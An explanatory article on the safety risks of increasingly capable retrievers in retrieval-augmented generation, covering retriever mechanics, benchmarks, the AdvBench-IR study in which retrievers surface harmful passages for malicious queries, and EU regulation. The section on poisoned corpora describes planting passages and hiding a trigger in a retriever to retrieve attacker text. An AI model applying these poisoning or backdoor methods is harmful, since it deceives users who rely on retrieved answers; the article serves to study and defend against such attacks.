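# Safety risks of more capable retrievers used with large language models

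## How retrievers work and how they have improved

A retriever is the part of a search system that ranks passages from a collection of text by how well they match a query. Web search engines, library catalogues and company intranets all contain one. For decades the ranked list went to a person, but now it often goes to a large language model, which writes an answer from the top few passages. Retrievers are now part of chatbots, coding assistants and research tools.

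Most safety work on systems that combine a retriever with a language model concerns the language model, called the generator, which writes the answer. Developers train it to decline dangerous requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Meanwhile, retrievers have become much better at finding exactly what people ask for, and some people ask for dangerous information. Whether this makes the combined system more harmful depends on how a request moves through it, which is easiest to follow with a harmless example.

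### From corpus to answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot that draws on Wikipedia, "How can someone reduce exposure to pollen during allergy season?" This sample question comes from NVIDIA's (2026) documentation for its embedding model Nemotron-3-Embed-8B.

Before any question arrives, the operator chooses a collection of text, called the corpus, and splits it into passages, because a whole article takes up too much of a prompt and usually covers too many subjects to match any one question well. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, split English Wikipedia by paragraph into 20,464,398 passages. The operator then stores the passages in a searchable form, called the index. When a question comes in, the retriever scores passages against it and returns the best *k*; An and colleagues set *k* to five. The software places these passages in the generator's prompt along with the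 question and an instruction, such as to answer only from the documents supplied, and the generator writes its reply.

This arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An and colleagues write it as

$$r = G(i \oplus D_k \oplus q)$$

where *q* is the question, $D_k$ the *k* passages from the retriever, *i* the instruction, *G* the generator and *r* the response; $\oplus$ joins the pieces of text into one prompt. Without retrieval, $D_k$ drops out and the generator has only what it absorbed in training. So whatever a better retriever does to the answer, for good or ill, it does through $D_k$.

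Many systems run a reranker before adding retrieved passages to the prompt. A reranker is a slower model that scores each passage together with the query, so operators run it only on the short list the retriever returns.

### Matching words and matching meaning

An and colleagues used BM25, a scoring formula from the 1990s. It scores a passage by adding up a contribution from each query word the passage contains. A word that few passages contain, such as "pollen", contributes far more than a common one such as "during". Each repetition of a word raises the score by less than the one before, and a long passage needs more occurrences than a short one to score as high. Search is fast because an index lists the passages where each word appears, and BM25 needs no training. It does well on names, part numbers and rare technical terms, but fails when the question and answer use different vocabulary.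 For example, someone who asks how to stop sneezing every spring shares no distinctive word with NVIDIA's sample passage, which begins "People with pollen allergy can reduce exposure by staying indoors".

Dense retrievers avoid this by comparing embeddings. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In Google's EmbeddingGemma 2, the network computes a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), averages these vectors and scales the result to length one, which gives 768 numbers per text (Schechter Vera, Dua et al., *EmbeddingGemma 2*, 2026). The operator embeds all the passages in advance, so only the query needs to be embedded at search time.

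The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity: the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of hundreds, with the pollen question at $q = (2, 1, 2)$, a passage of pollen advice at $a = (1, 2, 2)$ and a passage about eczema at $b = (2, -2, 1)$. Each vector has length 3, so

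$$\cos(q,a) = \frac{2\cdot1 + 1\cdot2 + 2\cdot2}{3\cdot3} = \frac{8}{9} \approx 0.89, \qquad \cos(q,b) = \frac{2\cdot2 + 1\cdot(-2) + 2\cdot1}{3\cdot3} = \frac{4}{9} \approx 0.44$$

and the retriever puts the pollen advice first. With the real model, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers, NVIDIA reports a similarity of 0.80 between the pollen question and the pollen advice, 0.11 for the eczema passage, and roughly zero for two snippets of Python code.

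The network learns where to place texts from pairs, each consisting of a query and a passage that answers it. The standard training objective is a contrastive loss, which for one query is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)/\tau} + \sum_{p^-} e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $p^+$ is the relevant passage, the $p^-$ are other passages, sim is cosine similarity, and $\tau$, the temperature, is a small constant that magnifies differences in similarity. The loss approaches zero only when the query is much closer to the relevant passage than to any of the others. With the toy vectors and $\tau = 0.1$, the loss is about 0.01 if the pollen advice is the relevant passage. If the training data marked the eczema passage as relevant instead, the loss would be about 4.5, and training would shift the vectors to bring that passage closer to the query.

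Some of the other passages do not need to be collected separately, because in a batch of training pairs, every other query's answer can serve as a wrong answer. Developers also add "hard negatives", near misses such as a passage on how pollen fertilises plants, to teach finer distinctions. Schechter Vera and colleagues use both, along with a term that keeps different queries apart. The formula does not depend on what a passage is about or what a reader might do with it, so a dangerous question paired with its answer would train the network in the same way as a pair about pollen.

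### How researchers measure a retriever

Top-*k* accuracy is the share of queries for which a correct passage is among the first *k* results. If the pollen advice comes third, the query counts as a failure at *k* = 1 and a success at *k* = 5. For RAG, the natural *k* is the number of passages that reach the prompt. The definition of a correct passage is a convention. In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) follow common practice for trivia questions and accept any passage that contains the reference answer, so a passage that mentions the right name without answering the question will sometimes count as correct.

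Leaderboards mostly use NDCG@10, a graded measure that gives a relevant passage less credit the lower it ranks in the top ten. A relevant passage gets full credit in first place, half in third, and a little under 0.3 in tenth. The score is the total credit divided by the total for the best possible ordering.

BEIR, a benchmark that Thakur and colleagues released in 2021, gathers 18 retrieval datasets from fields such as biomedicine, finance and fact-checking, and tests retrievers that have not been trained on them. Several early dense retrievers did worse than BM25 outside the material they had trained on. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) is broader. According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), it fixes the datasets, task categories and metrics so that models' scores can be compared directly. *MMTEB*, its multilingual expansion, covers over 250 languages with more than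 500 tasks, some of which test whether a model follows instructions.

MTEB's overall score is an average across several task types, including retrieval, classification, clustering and matching translated sentences. EmbeddingGemma 2 scored 61.36 on the multilingual average, compared with 61.15 for its predecessor, and Schechter Vera and colleagues attribute the gain to translation matching and classification. A higher MTEB average is therefore weak evidence of better search unless the retrieval scores rise too.

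### What made retrievers more capable

DPR (2020) and Contriever (2022), dense retrievers that researchers still use as baselines, are built on BERT, a comparatively small text-encoding network from 2018. Developers now mostly start from a large language model, which already encodes a lot of information about the world and how people phrase things. Most language models process text from left to right, so the vector for each word reflects only what came before it. To turn such a model into a retriever, developers remove this restriction, replace the output that predicts the next word with a pooling step that yields one vector, and train on the contrastive loss. Perplexity, an AI search company, reported that two-way processing improved results on retrieval tasks by about one percentage point, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity open-sources embedding models that match Google and Alibaba*.

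BehnamGhader and colleagues tested older and newer retrievers on harmless questions about Wikipedia, as a control for their tests on malicious ones. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the older retrievers DPR and Contriever put a correct passage first 44.5% and 40.6% of the time, while four newer retrievers built on language models did so 50.2% to 62.7% of the time. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, the older retrievers scored about 53% and the newer ones 67% to 75%. The underlying language models can't explain the whole gap, because the newer retrievers also had more and better training data. Microsoft (2026) trained its Harrier model on more than 2 billion loosely matched pairs, many of them synthetic text from GPT-5, and then on 10 million higher-quality pairs, and saw consistent gains as the data grew.

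Retrievers built on language models can also take instructions. In the simplest form, the software puts a fixed phrase before the query to name the type of task. EmbeddingGemma 2, for example, expects "task: search result" before a search query. Instruction-following retrievers such as Promptriever also accept conditions in ordinary language. A user can ask for pollen advice for someone who works outdoors, excluding medication. BM25 would treat "medication" as another search term and rank the unwanted passages higher, while an instruction-following retriever can, at its best, apply the condition when ranking. This precision makes these retrievers useful to specialists, but BehnamGhader and colleagues also used it for malicious ends.

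The remaining change is outside the retriever, in how searches are made. In plain RAG, the software searches once, using the user's own words. A search agent is a language model that decides when to search and what to search for, often several times. For example, it might look up which plants flower in May, then search for a local forecast, then for advice specific to grass pollen. Microsoft presents Harrier as a foundation for such agents, but it reports only embedding benchmark scores, which don't measure an agent's answers. Two other reports give some direct evidence of how better retrieval affects agents. Zong, Saberi Movahed and Yang (2026), in *NVIDIA Nemotron embeddings for agentic search in OpenSearch*, report that a stronger embedding model improved the relevance of an agent's results on BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that take reasoning to match with their sources. Oldridge (2026),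 in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank*, finds that adding a reranker raised retrieval accuracy while agents used fewer tokens. Repeated search complicates comparisons between retrievers, because an agent that gets poor results can search again.

### The leading models of 2026

Harrier's largest version took first place on the multilingual MTEB in April 2026, beating the previous best score of 72.3. It still held first place on 14 October, according to Future AGI's *Best Embedding Models in 2026 on the Live MTEB Leaderboard*. RTEB, a newer benchmark restricted to search tasks, is a better guide to retrieval alone. NVIDIA claimed the lead on RTEB in July with Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, and Oldridge claims that the Nemotron family held the lead as of 30 November.

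| Benchmark | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTEB multilingual v2 (mean of 131 tasks) | Harrier-OSS-v1-27B (Microsoft) | 74.27 | Microsoft |
| | Qwen3-Embedding-8B (Alibaba) | 70.58 | Future AGI |
| | Gemini Embedding 2 (Google) | 69.9 | Microsoft |
| | text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI) | 58.92 | Microsoft |
| MTEB English v2 (mean of 41 tasks) | ingot-8b-r3 | 75.98 | Future AGI |
| | Qwen3-Embedding-8B (Alibaba) | 75.23 | Future AGI |
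| RTEB (16 public tasks, NDCG@10) | Nemotron-3-Embed-8B (NVIDIA) | 78.46 | NVIDIA |

Scores from different benchmarks can't be compared, and even within one benchmark some models have an advantage because their developers trained them on part of the test material. MTEB publishes a "zero-shot" share, the proportion of tasks for which a model had no such training. Future AGI, which sells evaluation software, reports a share of 95% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B on the English leaderboard but only 48% for QZhou-Embedding, which has a slightly higher mean score (75.97). The table in The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model* lists a share of 78% for Harrier on the multilingual leaderboard.

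Retriever rankings still change quickly. NVIDIA's NV-Embed-v2 led the original English leaderboard in August 2024 and stood 24th on its successor in October 2026. This matters for the safety evidence because NV-Embed is among the strongest retrievers that BehnamGhader and colleagues tested. Small retrievers have also become more capable. Harrier's smallest version, which has 270 million parameters and is free for anyone to download, scores 66.5 on the multilingual leaderboard, well above OpenAI's commercial model. The compressed, text-only form of EmbeddingGemma 2 needs 191 MB of memory on a Pixel phone, and no provider monitors the queries when a retriever runs on a phone.

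### Who the attacker is

People use "retriever safety" for at least three different problems, including corpus poisoning and corpus leakage. In corpus poisoning, an outsider plants passages to mislead ordinary users. For example, someone asks who runs Apple, the retriever returns a forged passage, and the generator repeats the wrong name. The attack works by deceiving the retriever, and the user is the victim. In corpus leakage, an outsider uses the system's answers to extract text that the operator meant to keep private, such as customer records behind a support chatbot. This harms whoever owns the text or appears in it.

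A malicious user can get unsafe answers without forging passages or breaking into the system. An and colleagues describe a user who seeks such answers by "directly asking harmful questions", and they study this threat with an untampered corpus. The retriever works as intended, and better ranking helps the user find what they want. The rest of the discussion concerns this threat.

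## Why retrievers are tested less for safety than generators

Developers have much more material for testing how generators respond to malicious requests than for testing retrievers. For generators, An and colleagues drew 5,592 harmful questions from nine existing datasets. They also describe several established ways of making generators safer, including training on examples of safe behaviour, output filters, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. When BehnamGhader and colleagues set out in 2025 to measure how well retrievers answer malicious queries, they had to build their own collection of harmful passages. The gap has technical causes, but it also reflects what researchers have chosen to study, and European law does little to close it.

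### Ranking leaves no room for refusal

A generator can decline a request because a refusal is text, and safety training makes that text more likely after a dangerous question. A retriever only ranks passages and returns the *k* that score highest. With *k* = 5, it returns five passages whether the query is a question about pollen, a question about nerve agents or a string of random letters. If the corpus contains nothing on nerve agents, the five passages are useless to the user, but that protection would disappear if someone added a nerve agent manual to the corpus.

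An operator can set a cutoff, for example a minimum cosine similarity of 0.5, so that the software returns no passage that scores below it. This helps when the query is random letters, but it does little against a malicious query whose answer is in the corpus. The passage with the answer scores high, so the software still returns it after the cutoff removes the useless ones.

Many retrievers are now built from language models, some of which have had safety training. BehnamGhader and colleagues tested two retrievers of this kind, LLM2Vec and Promptriever, and found that the safety training transferred poorly. LLM2Vec ranked the right passage first for more malicious queries than any of the other five retrievers in the study. The training probably transfers poorly because developers remove the part of the model that produces words, and the model had learned to refuse only in words. The embedding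 may still contain information about how dangerous a request is, but the retriever ranks passages by similarity and does not use that information separately.

Retrievers don't have to work this way. Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *ShieldRAG*, a paper for the AAAI-26 conference, train one network to estimate both how relevant a passage *d* is to the query, $u(q,d)$, and how likely the passage is to be safe, $s(d)$. The retriever then ranks by

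$$S(q,d) = u(q,d) + \lambda\, s(d)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much safety counts. Suppose a toxic passage has a relevance of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.1, while a harmless one has 0.6 and 0.9. With $\lambda = 0$ the toxic passage comes first. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it scores 0.95 against 1.05 and drops to second place. The system also discards passages outright if they look too toxic, which is about as close to a refusal as a ranking can get. To keep search quality from suffering, a further term in training penalises the network for departing from its original ranking.

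The safety score depends only on the passage, so a passage gets the same score whether a toxicologist or a poisoner is searching. It also depends on what Yang and colleagues trained the network to recognise. The examples in their paper are prejudice, insults and hostile claims about climate change, so the network may not rate dry, accurate instructions for making a poison as toxic.

### Benchmarks reward relevance

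Suppose a retrieval benchmark included a request for a nerve-agent recipe and marked a working recipe as the relevant passage. A retriever would get a perfect NDCG@10 of 1 for ranking the recipe first and 0 for leaving it out. Developers who compete on such a benchmark have no reason to train retrievers to leave out harmful passages, and some reason not to, since it could lower their scores.

BehnamGhader and colleagues used the ordinary measure, top-*k* accuracy, but counted a high score on malicious queries as bad. This makes the test easy to run, but a retriever can look safe just because it is bad at searching. A useful safety score would have to rise when a retriever finds answers to harmless queries and fall when it finds answers to malicious ones.

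Most figures that developers publish measure search quality. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025), the report on Alibaba's family of embedding models and rerankers, bases its claim to state-of-the-art performance on benchmarks, including several retrieval tasks. It also presents customisable instructions as a practical feature for developers. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026), on a later family that also handles images, gives its largest embedding model a mean score of 67.9 on MMTEB, slightly below text-only Qwen3 models of similar size. The leaderboard scores of Harrier and Nemotron are of the same type. These scores measure performance across a range of tasks, but not how readily a model would retrieve harmful material such as a bomb recipe, so a higher score is not evidence that a model is more or less safe.

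Safety tests are also harder to build for retrievers. A researcher can test a generator with only a list of harmful requests, because the generator writes the answers, but testing a retriever also requires a collection of harmful passages for it to search. BehnamGhader and colleagues started from AdvBench, an existing set of 520 harmful requests for testing generators. They found real harmful passages difficult to collect, so they had a language model without safety training write one for each request. Yang and colleagues ran into a similar problem with toxic text. They point out that labelling it requires experts and exposes them to psychologically harmful material.

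### Research on poisoned and leaking corpora

Some safety research does cover retrievers. An and colleagues, BehnamGhader and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all survey this work and find that it concentrates on corpus poisoning. Yang and colleagues describe increasingly subtle attacks. Zhong and colleagues (2023) showed that a few altered passages can mislead retrievers across several subject areas. Zou and colleagues (2024) planted text that made the generator give an answer the attacker chose. Long and colleagues (2024) hid a trigger in a retriever so that grammatical errors would make it retrieve the planted text.

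These attacks can make a retriever miss most of the correct passages. In Yang and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, an ordinary retriever found 75% of the correct passages in its top five results. After the attack, it found only 7%, and 99% of queries returned at least one planted passage. ShieldRAG reduced the share of queries that returned a planted passage to zero and raised the share of correct passages found to 76%. Because the attacks are so effective and their results so easy to measure, it makes sense that researchers have focused on them.

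But the defences do little to stop a malicious user. Many of them check for signs of tampering, such as text that a language model finds improbable or embeddings that cluster suspiciously. A genuine manual has no such signs, because its author wrote it for people to read and it matches the query because it is relevant. Another defence has the generator answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so that a single forged passage can't determine the final answer. If all five passages are genuine and agree, this would only make the dangerous answer more reliable.

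The measures overlook the possibility that the user is the attacker, too. Yang and colleagues also use AdvBench, but they count an attack as successful only when a planted passage appears in the results. They treat high recall of the reference passages as a sign of quality, whereas BehnamGhader and colleagues treat successful retrieval on AdvBench as the danger. The two studies may have used very different reference passages, so their numbers don't necessarily conflict, but whether researchers treat successful retrieval as good or dangerous depends on who they think the attacker is.

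Research on corpus leakage treats the user as the attacker, but it counts only the disclosure of private text as harm. Instructions for making a weapon that anyone can read online are not private, so returning them does not count as a leak.

An and colleagues found that most safety research on generators tests them without retrieval, so it doesn't make up for the lack of safety tests on retrievers. In 2025, they knew of no red-teaming method designed for RAG.

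### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and these duties cover a retriever only if it counts as such a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. An embedding model generates a list of numbers, so it fails the second condition however much computation went into it. A chess program, one of the Commission's examples of a model outside the rules, fails it too.

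That reading is an inference from the criterion, and the Commission allows exceptions. A model that doesn't meet the criterion can still qualify if it shows "significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. Someone could argue that a model tested on hundreds of MMTEB tasks does so, but this would be hard to defend given why the Commission requires language. The Commission holds that models that generate language can communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives such a wide range of capabilities.

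It is less clear which duties apply when a retriever is built from a language model. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. An embedding model that Alibaba makes from its own Qwen3 language model might therefore count as a stage of Qwen3 and be subject to the same duties. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, an organisation that modifies another organisation's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

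Converting a language model into a retriever takes far less than that. Training costs roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so an 8-billion-parameter model that learned from 10 trillion tokens would have needed

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{13} = 4.8 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

and a third of that is $1.6 \times 10^{23}$. Further training on 100 million pairs of 500 tokens each would take about $2.4 \times 10^{21}$, or half a percent of the original. Two nearly identical retrievers could thus have a different legal status because of who trained them.

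Even a retriever that inherits its parent's duties would probably not have to be tested for misuse. The basic duties cover technical documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data. The Act requires adversarial testing only for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, though the Commission can also designate smaller models. By the same estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 200 trillion tokens to exceed that threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. However, the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

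The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates services that people use, whatever models run inside them. Its strictest rules apply to search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* notes that it was the first AI chatbot to be designated, and that OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU.

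By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks that its service creates, including the spread of illegal content and threats to public security. An outside auditor will check its compliance every year, and fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue. These duties could well cover what ChatGPT's search returns for a malicious query, although the risk categories are broad and don't specify a test. Approved researchers will also be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risk, which might let outsiders examine malicious search on a large commercial service in detail for the first time.

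Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) draws on Politico's reporting to argue that it leaves conversations largely uncovered. A request for the names of local election candidates should fall under the DSA, but a discussion of whom to vote for may not. By the same logic, a dangerous question might be covered only when ChatGPT looks up the answer instead of answering from memory. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) interpret the designation more broadly. OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and they think the chat function could be one. They are not neutral, since they argued for such a designation in 2023, but the Commission has not yet ruled out their interpretation.

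Most retrievers will stay outside the DSA's strictest rules. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the law defines a search engine as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites", so a company's search over its own documents would not qualify, and neither would an embedding model that someone downloads and runs at home. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, a legal commentary, advises other services with retrieval features and many European users to prepare for designation, and warns that duties under the DSA and the AI Act don't fully match.

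### Whether lighter scrutiny makes sense

It is reasonable to argue that retrievers don't need their own safeguards. A retriever can only find text that already exists, and whoever hosts a dangerous document can remove it for every search engine at once, although text that is already public may still do more harm once it is easy to find. The generator also has more information for judging a request. It can use the whole conversation, the retrieved passages and its own draft answer, whereas a typical dense retriever compares two lists of numbers. Someone who asks which mushrooms destroy the liver may be a forager, a doctor or a poisoner, and all three need the same passage. If the generator refuses to answer the doctor, she can explain why she is asking, but if the retriever silently drops the passage, she may conclude that it doesn't exist.

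These arguments assume that a host or a generator will intervene. Neither can do so when someone searches a downloaded corpus with a downloaded retriever and reads the passages directly. The host may also be anonymous or unwilling to act.

Even when the generator is well tested, separate tests of a system's parts can miss a failure of the whole. A standard safety test examines $G(i \oplus q)$, the generator's response to an instruction and a question. A retrieval benchmark examines whether the retrieved passages $D_k$ are relevant, and a corpus check examines passages one by one. None of these tests covers $G(i \oplus D_k \oplus q)$, the response the user receives. An and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful questions on its own and to 9.2% when it also received passages from Wikipedia, most of them harmless. This result shows that parts that look safe separately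 can fail together. It doesn't show that a better retriever makes the failure worse, because their retriever was BM25.

It may therefore be sensible to use a retriever that doesn't refuse queries itself, provided that someone tests the system it belongs to. Testers need to know what the retriever is likely to return for a malicious query, and relevance benchmarks don't measure this.

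## How retrievers answer malicious queries

In 2025, BehnamGhader and colleagues tested six retrievers directly by putting harmful passages in a corpus and counting how often each retriever found the right one for a malicious query. Most of the published evidence comes from their results.

### The AdvBench-IR test

BehnamGhader and colleagues used the 520 requests in AdvBench as queries. The requests cover cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, misinformation, harassment, and other illegal activities. For each one, the researchers had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, write a four-step article in the style of Wikipedia. They used LlamaGuard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to confirm that the articles were harmful. They then split the articles into 1,796 passages of at most 100 tokens and added them to a December 2018 copy of English Wikipedia. The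 queries and harmful passages together are called AdvBench-IR.

DPR and Contriever are the two older retrievers, and the other four are LLM-based. All scores are percentages of queries.

| Retriever | Matching passage first | Matching passage in top five | Any harmful passage first | Natural Questions, top-1 | TriviaQA, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 15.96 | 34.42 | 43.08 | 44.52 | 53.12 |
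| Contriever | 50.19 | 71.92 | 90.77 | 40.58 | 53.09 |
| Promptriever | 49.23 | 78.08 | 99.42 | 50.22 | 66.83 |
| BGE-en-icl | 52.69 | 78.46 | 93.85 | 62.66 | 74.65 |
| NV-Embed | 59.04 | 78.46 | 97.50 | 59.61 | 72.29 |
| LLM2Vec | 61.35 | 81.92 | 99.04 | 50.91 | 66.62 |

Five of the six retrievers put a harmful passage first for over 90% of queries, but none put the matching passage first for more than 62%. The first figure counts any of the 1,796 harmful passages, whatever its subject. A passage matches only if it comes from the article that Mistral wrote for that query.

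The strict measure misses some useful results because many AdvBench requests nearly repeat one another. For example, 24 of them concern bombs. If a retriever answers one of these with a passage that Mistral generated for another, the result counts as a miss even if the passage answers the query just as well. The loose measure counts some useless results, such as a passage on credit card fraud returned for a query about bombs. For LLM2Vec, the share of queries with a useful top result is probably between 61% and 99%.

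BehnamGhader and colleagues found that safety-trained generators answered more malicious requests when given retrieved passages. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) suggests that the effect depends mostly on whether a passage contains the answer. Its generators gave the most harmful answers when one of the retrieved passages contained it, while passages merely on the same topic had mixed effects.

Users are more likely to find the matching passage if they look further down the list. The four LLM-based retrievers ranked it in the top 20 for 90% to 93% of queries and in the top 100 for 96% to 99%. Even DPR ranked it in the top 100 for 77%. Few people would read 100 passages, but a reranker can sort them by relevance.

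Every retriever except DPR ranked the matching passage first less often for queries about chemical and biological weapons and drugs than it did on average. BGE-en-icl ranked the match first for only 25% of these queries, but in the top five for 78%. The reason may be that some requests are near-duplicates, so several similar passages about the same weapon could rank above the match. A correct answer could do the most damage in this category, but the published percentages imply that it contains only 32 queries, so a single query changes a score by about three points.

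### Why safety training did not carry over

LLM2Vec and Promptriever both start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained to refuse dangerous requests. NV-Embed and BGE-en-icl start from language models without such training. The two pairs found harmful passages at almost the same rate. LLM2Vec and Promptriever averaged 55.3% at top-1 and 80.0% at top-5, while NV-Embed and BGE-en-icl averaged 55.9% and 78.5%. This suggests that the ability to refuse did not carry over, but the comparison is rough because the developers also used different training data. A cleaner test would convert two versions of one language model, with and without safety training, into retrievers in the same way.

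The contrastive loss may be why the training failed to carry over, though the measurements don't establish this. Under this loss, anything the language model has learned about danger is useful only if it helps match queries with passages.

It might well help. Suppose that the last of three numbers in an embedding records how dangerous a text is. Let a request for a poison recipe be $q = (1, 2, 2)$, a passage with the recipe $a = (2, 1, 2)$, and a passage on first aid for the same poison $b = (2, 2, -1)$. All three vectors have length 3, so

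$$\cos(q,a) = \frac{1\cdot2 + 2\cdot1 + 2\cdot2}{3\cdot3} = \frac{8}{9} \approx 0.89, \qquad \cos(q,b) = \frac{1\cdot2 + 2\cdot2 + 2\cdot(-1)}{3\cdot3} = \frac{4}{9} \approx 0.44$$

and the recipe comes first. Without the last number, the similarities would be 0.80 for the recipe and 0.95 for the first-aid passage, and the order would be reversed. So a retriever that recognises danger could be better at finding dangerous text. LLM2Vec and Promptriever did put a harmful passage first more often than any other retriever, which fits this idea, but BehnamGhader and colleagues did not test it.

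A later experiment supports a related explanation. BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Vec-Gen*, point out that an ordinary embedding represents the query, whereas a language model's safety training appears in its response. They trained retrievers to give each query an embedding close to that of the response the language model would write, which for a malicious query is usually a refusal. With Qwen-3 models of four sizes, top-5 accuracy on AdvBench-IR fell by 6 to 11 points. For the largest model, it fell from 54.2% to 45.0%.

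The source of the training responses also made a difference. Retrievers trained on responses from the smallest Qwen-3 model generally found more harmful passages than the ordinary version did. This makes sense if refusals lower the score and the smallest model refuses less often.

The same experiment shows that the problem doesn't depend on training with pairs of queries and answers. The ordinary versions had learned only from unlabelled text, and they still found harmful passages. It seems to be enough for the embedding to represent the query.

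Even with the new embeddings, the largest model found the matching passage for 45% of malicious queries. One likely reason is that a refusal usually names its subject. "I can't help you make a bomb" is still about making bombs, so its embedding probably lies fairly close to those of passages on bomb-making.

Language models lose other abilities too when developers turn them into retrievers. *Fact or Facsimile?* compares 12 embedding models with the language models they came from and reports that accuracy on a test of factual knowledge fell by 12 to 43 percentage points. Even in a language model that still generates text, refusal training can fail to carry over to tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that training models to refuse in text cut their harmful tool calls by 20 to 62 points in three cases, but the method did not work cleanly on every model.

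### Whether harmful and ordinary skill rise together

BehnamGhader and colleagues describe performance on the harmless questions as "strongly correlated" with performance on AdvBench-IR. If this holds generally, each improvement in search also makes retrievers more useful to malicious users. As a check, the table below gives the correlation coefficient *r* between their published AdvBench-IR scores and their scores on each set of harmless questions. The coefficient is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

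| Retrievers included | Natural Questions, top-1 | TriviaQA, top-1 | Natural Questions, top-5 | TriviaQA, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| All except DPR | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| The four LLM-based retrievers | 0.01 | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.24 |

With only six retrievers, *r* must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only the top-5 figure for TriviaQA does.

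At top-1, a good part of the correlation comes from DPR, which scores far below the other retrievers on malicious queries. Its developers trained it on short factual questions, including some from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, whereas AdvBench consists mostly of commands. Contriever is about as old as DPR and did slightly worse on Natural Questions, but it ranked the matching passage first for three times as many malicious queries. This difference is larger than the one between Contriever and any of the newer retrievers.

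At top-5, the correlation still holds without DPR, but only because Contriever scores below the four newer retrievers on all three sets of queries. Among those four, there is no sign that retrievers that are better at ordinary search are also better at malicious search. BGE-en-icl scored highest on the harmless questions but came third of the four on malicious queries at top-1. LLM2Vec came first on malicious queries despite much lower scores on the harmless ones. However, the four retrievers' top-5 scores on malicious queries are within four points of each other, so a correlation would be hard to detect.

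The results therefore support a gap between older and newer retrievers more than a steady relationship. BehnamGhader and colleagues write that all four LLM-based retrievers beat DPR and Contriever on both malicious and harmless queries. This is true at top-5, but at top-1 Contriever slightly beat Promptriever on malicious queries, 261 to 256 out of 520. A difference of five queries is too small to show that either retriever is better.

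Comparing sizes of the same model gives cleaner evidence, because the training method stays the same. In tests by BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, larger versions of the ordinary Qwen-3 retriever did better on both malicious queries and standard retrieval tasks. Top-5 accuracy on AdvBench-IR rose from 31.5% with 0.6 billion parameters to 46.7% with 1.7 billion, 50.8% with 4 billion and 54.2% with 8 billion. The three larger versions scored 34.9, 41.1 and 42.7 on MTEB's retrieval tasks.

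Developers can apparently train a retriever to improve at general retrieval without improving as much at finding harmful passages. The largest version with response-based embeddings scored slightly higher than the ordinary version on MTEB retrieval (43.3 to 42.7), even though it found fewer harmful passages.

The 2025 and 2026 scores are not comparable. The 2026 paper describes a corpus of 1,796 passages, including harmless ones, while the 2025 paper counts 1,796 harmful passages before adding Wikipedia. The 2025 test also used an LLM2Vec model trained on labelled pairs.

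### Retrievers that follow instructions

Top-*k* accuracy doesn't measure how well an instruction-following retriever such as Promptriever applies a user's conditions. Samaya AI, which helped develop Promptriever, wanted it for complex professional searches that specify conditions such as a time range, an industry and what counts as relevant. Ordinary retrievers returned many irrelevant results for these searches.

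In *Promptriever*, Weller, Van Durme and colleagues (2024) trained a retriever on nearly 500,000 examples that they built from MS MARCO, a large set of web search queries with relevant passages. Each example has its own instruction. This matters because a network can ignore a phrase that is the same every time. It learns to use an instruction only if the instruction changes which passage is correct. For instance, advice on pollen that recommends a pill becomes a wrong answer once the user has excluded medication.

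Promptriever uses the same language model to embed queries and passages. The operator embeds the passages in advance, so an instruction can only move the query's embedding, ideally towards passages that meet the instruction's condition and away from those that don't.

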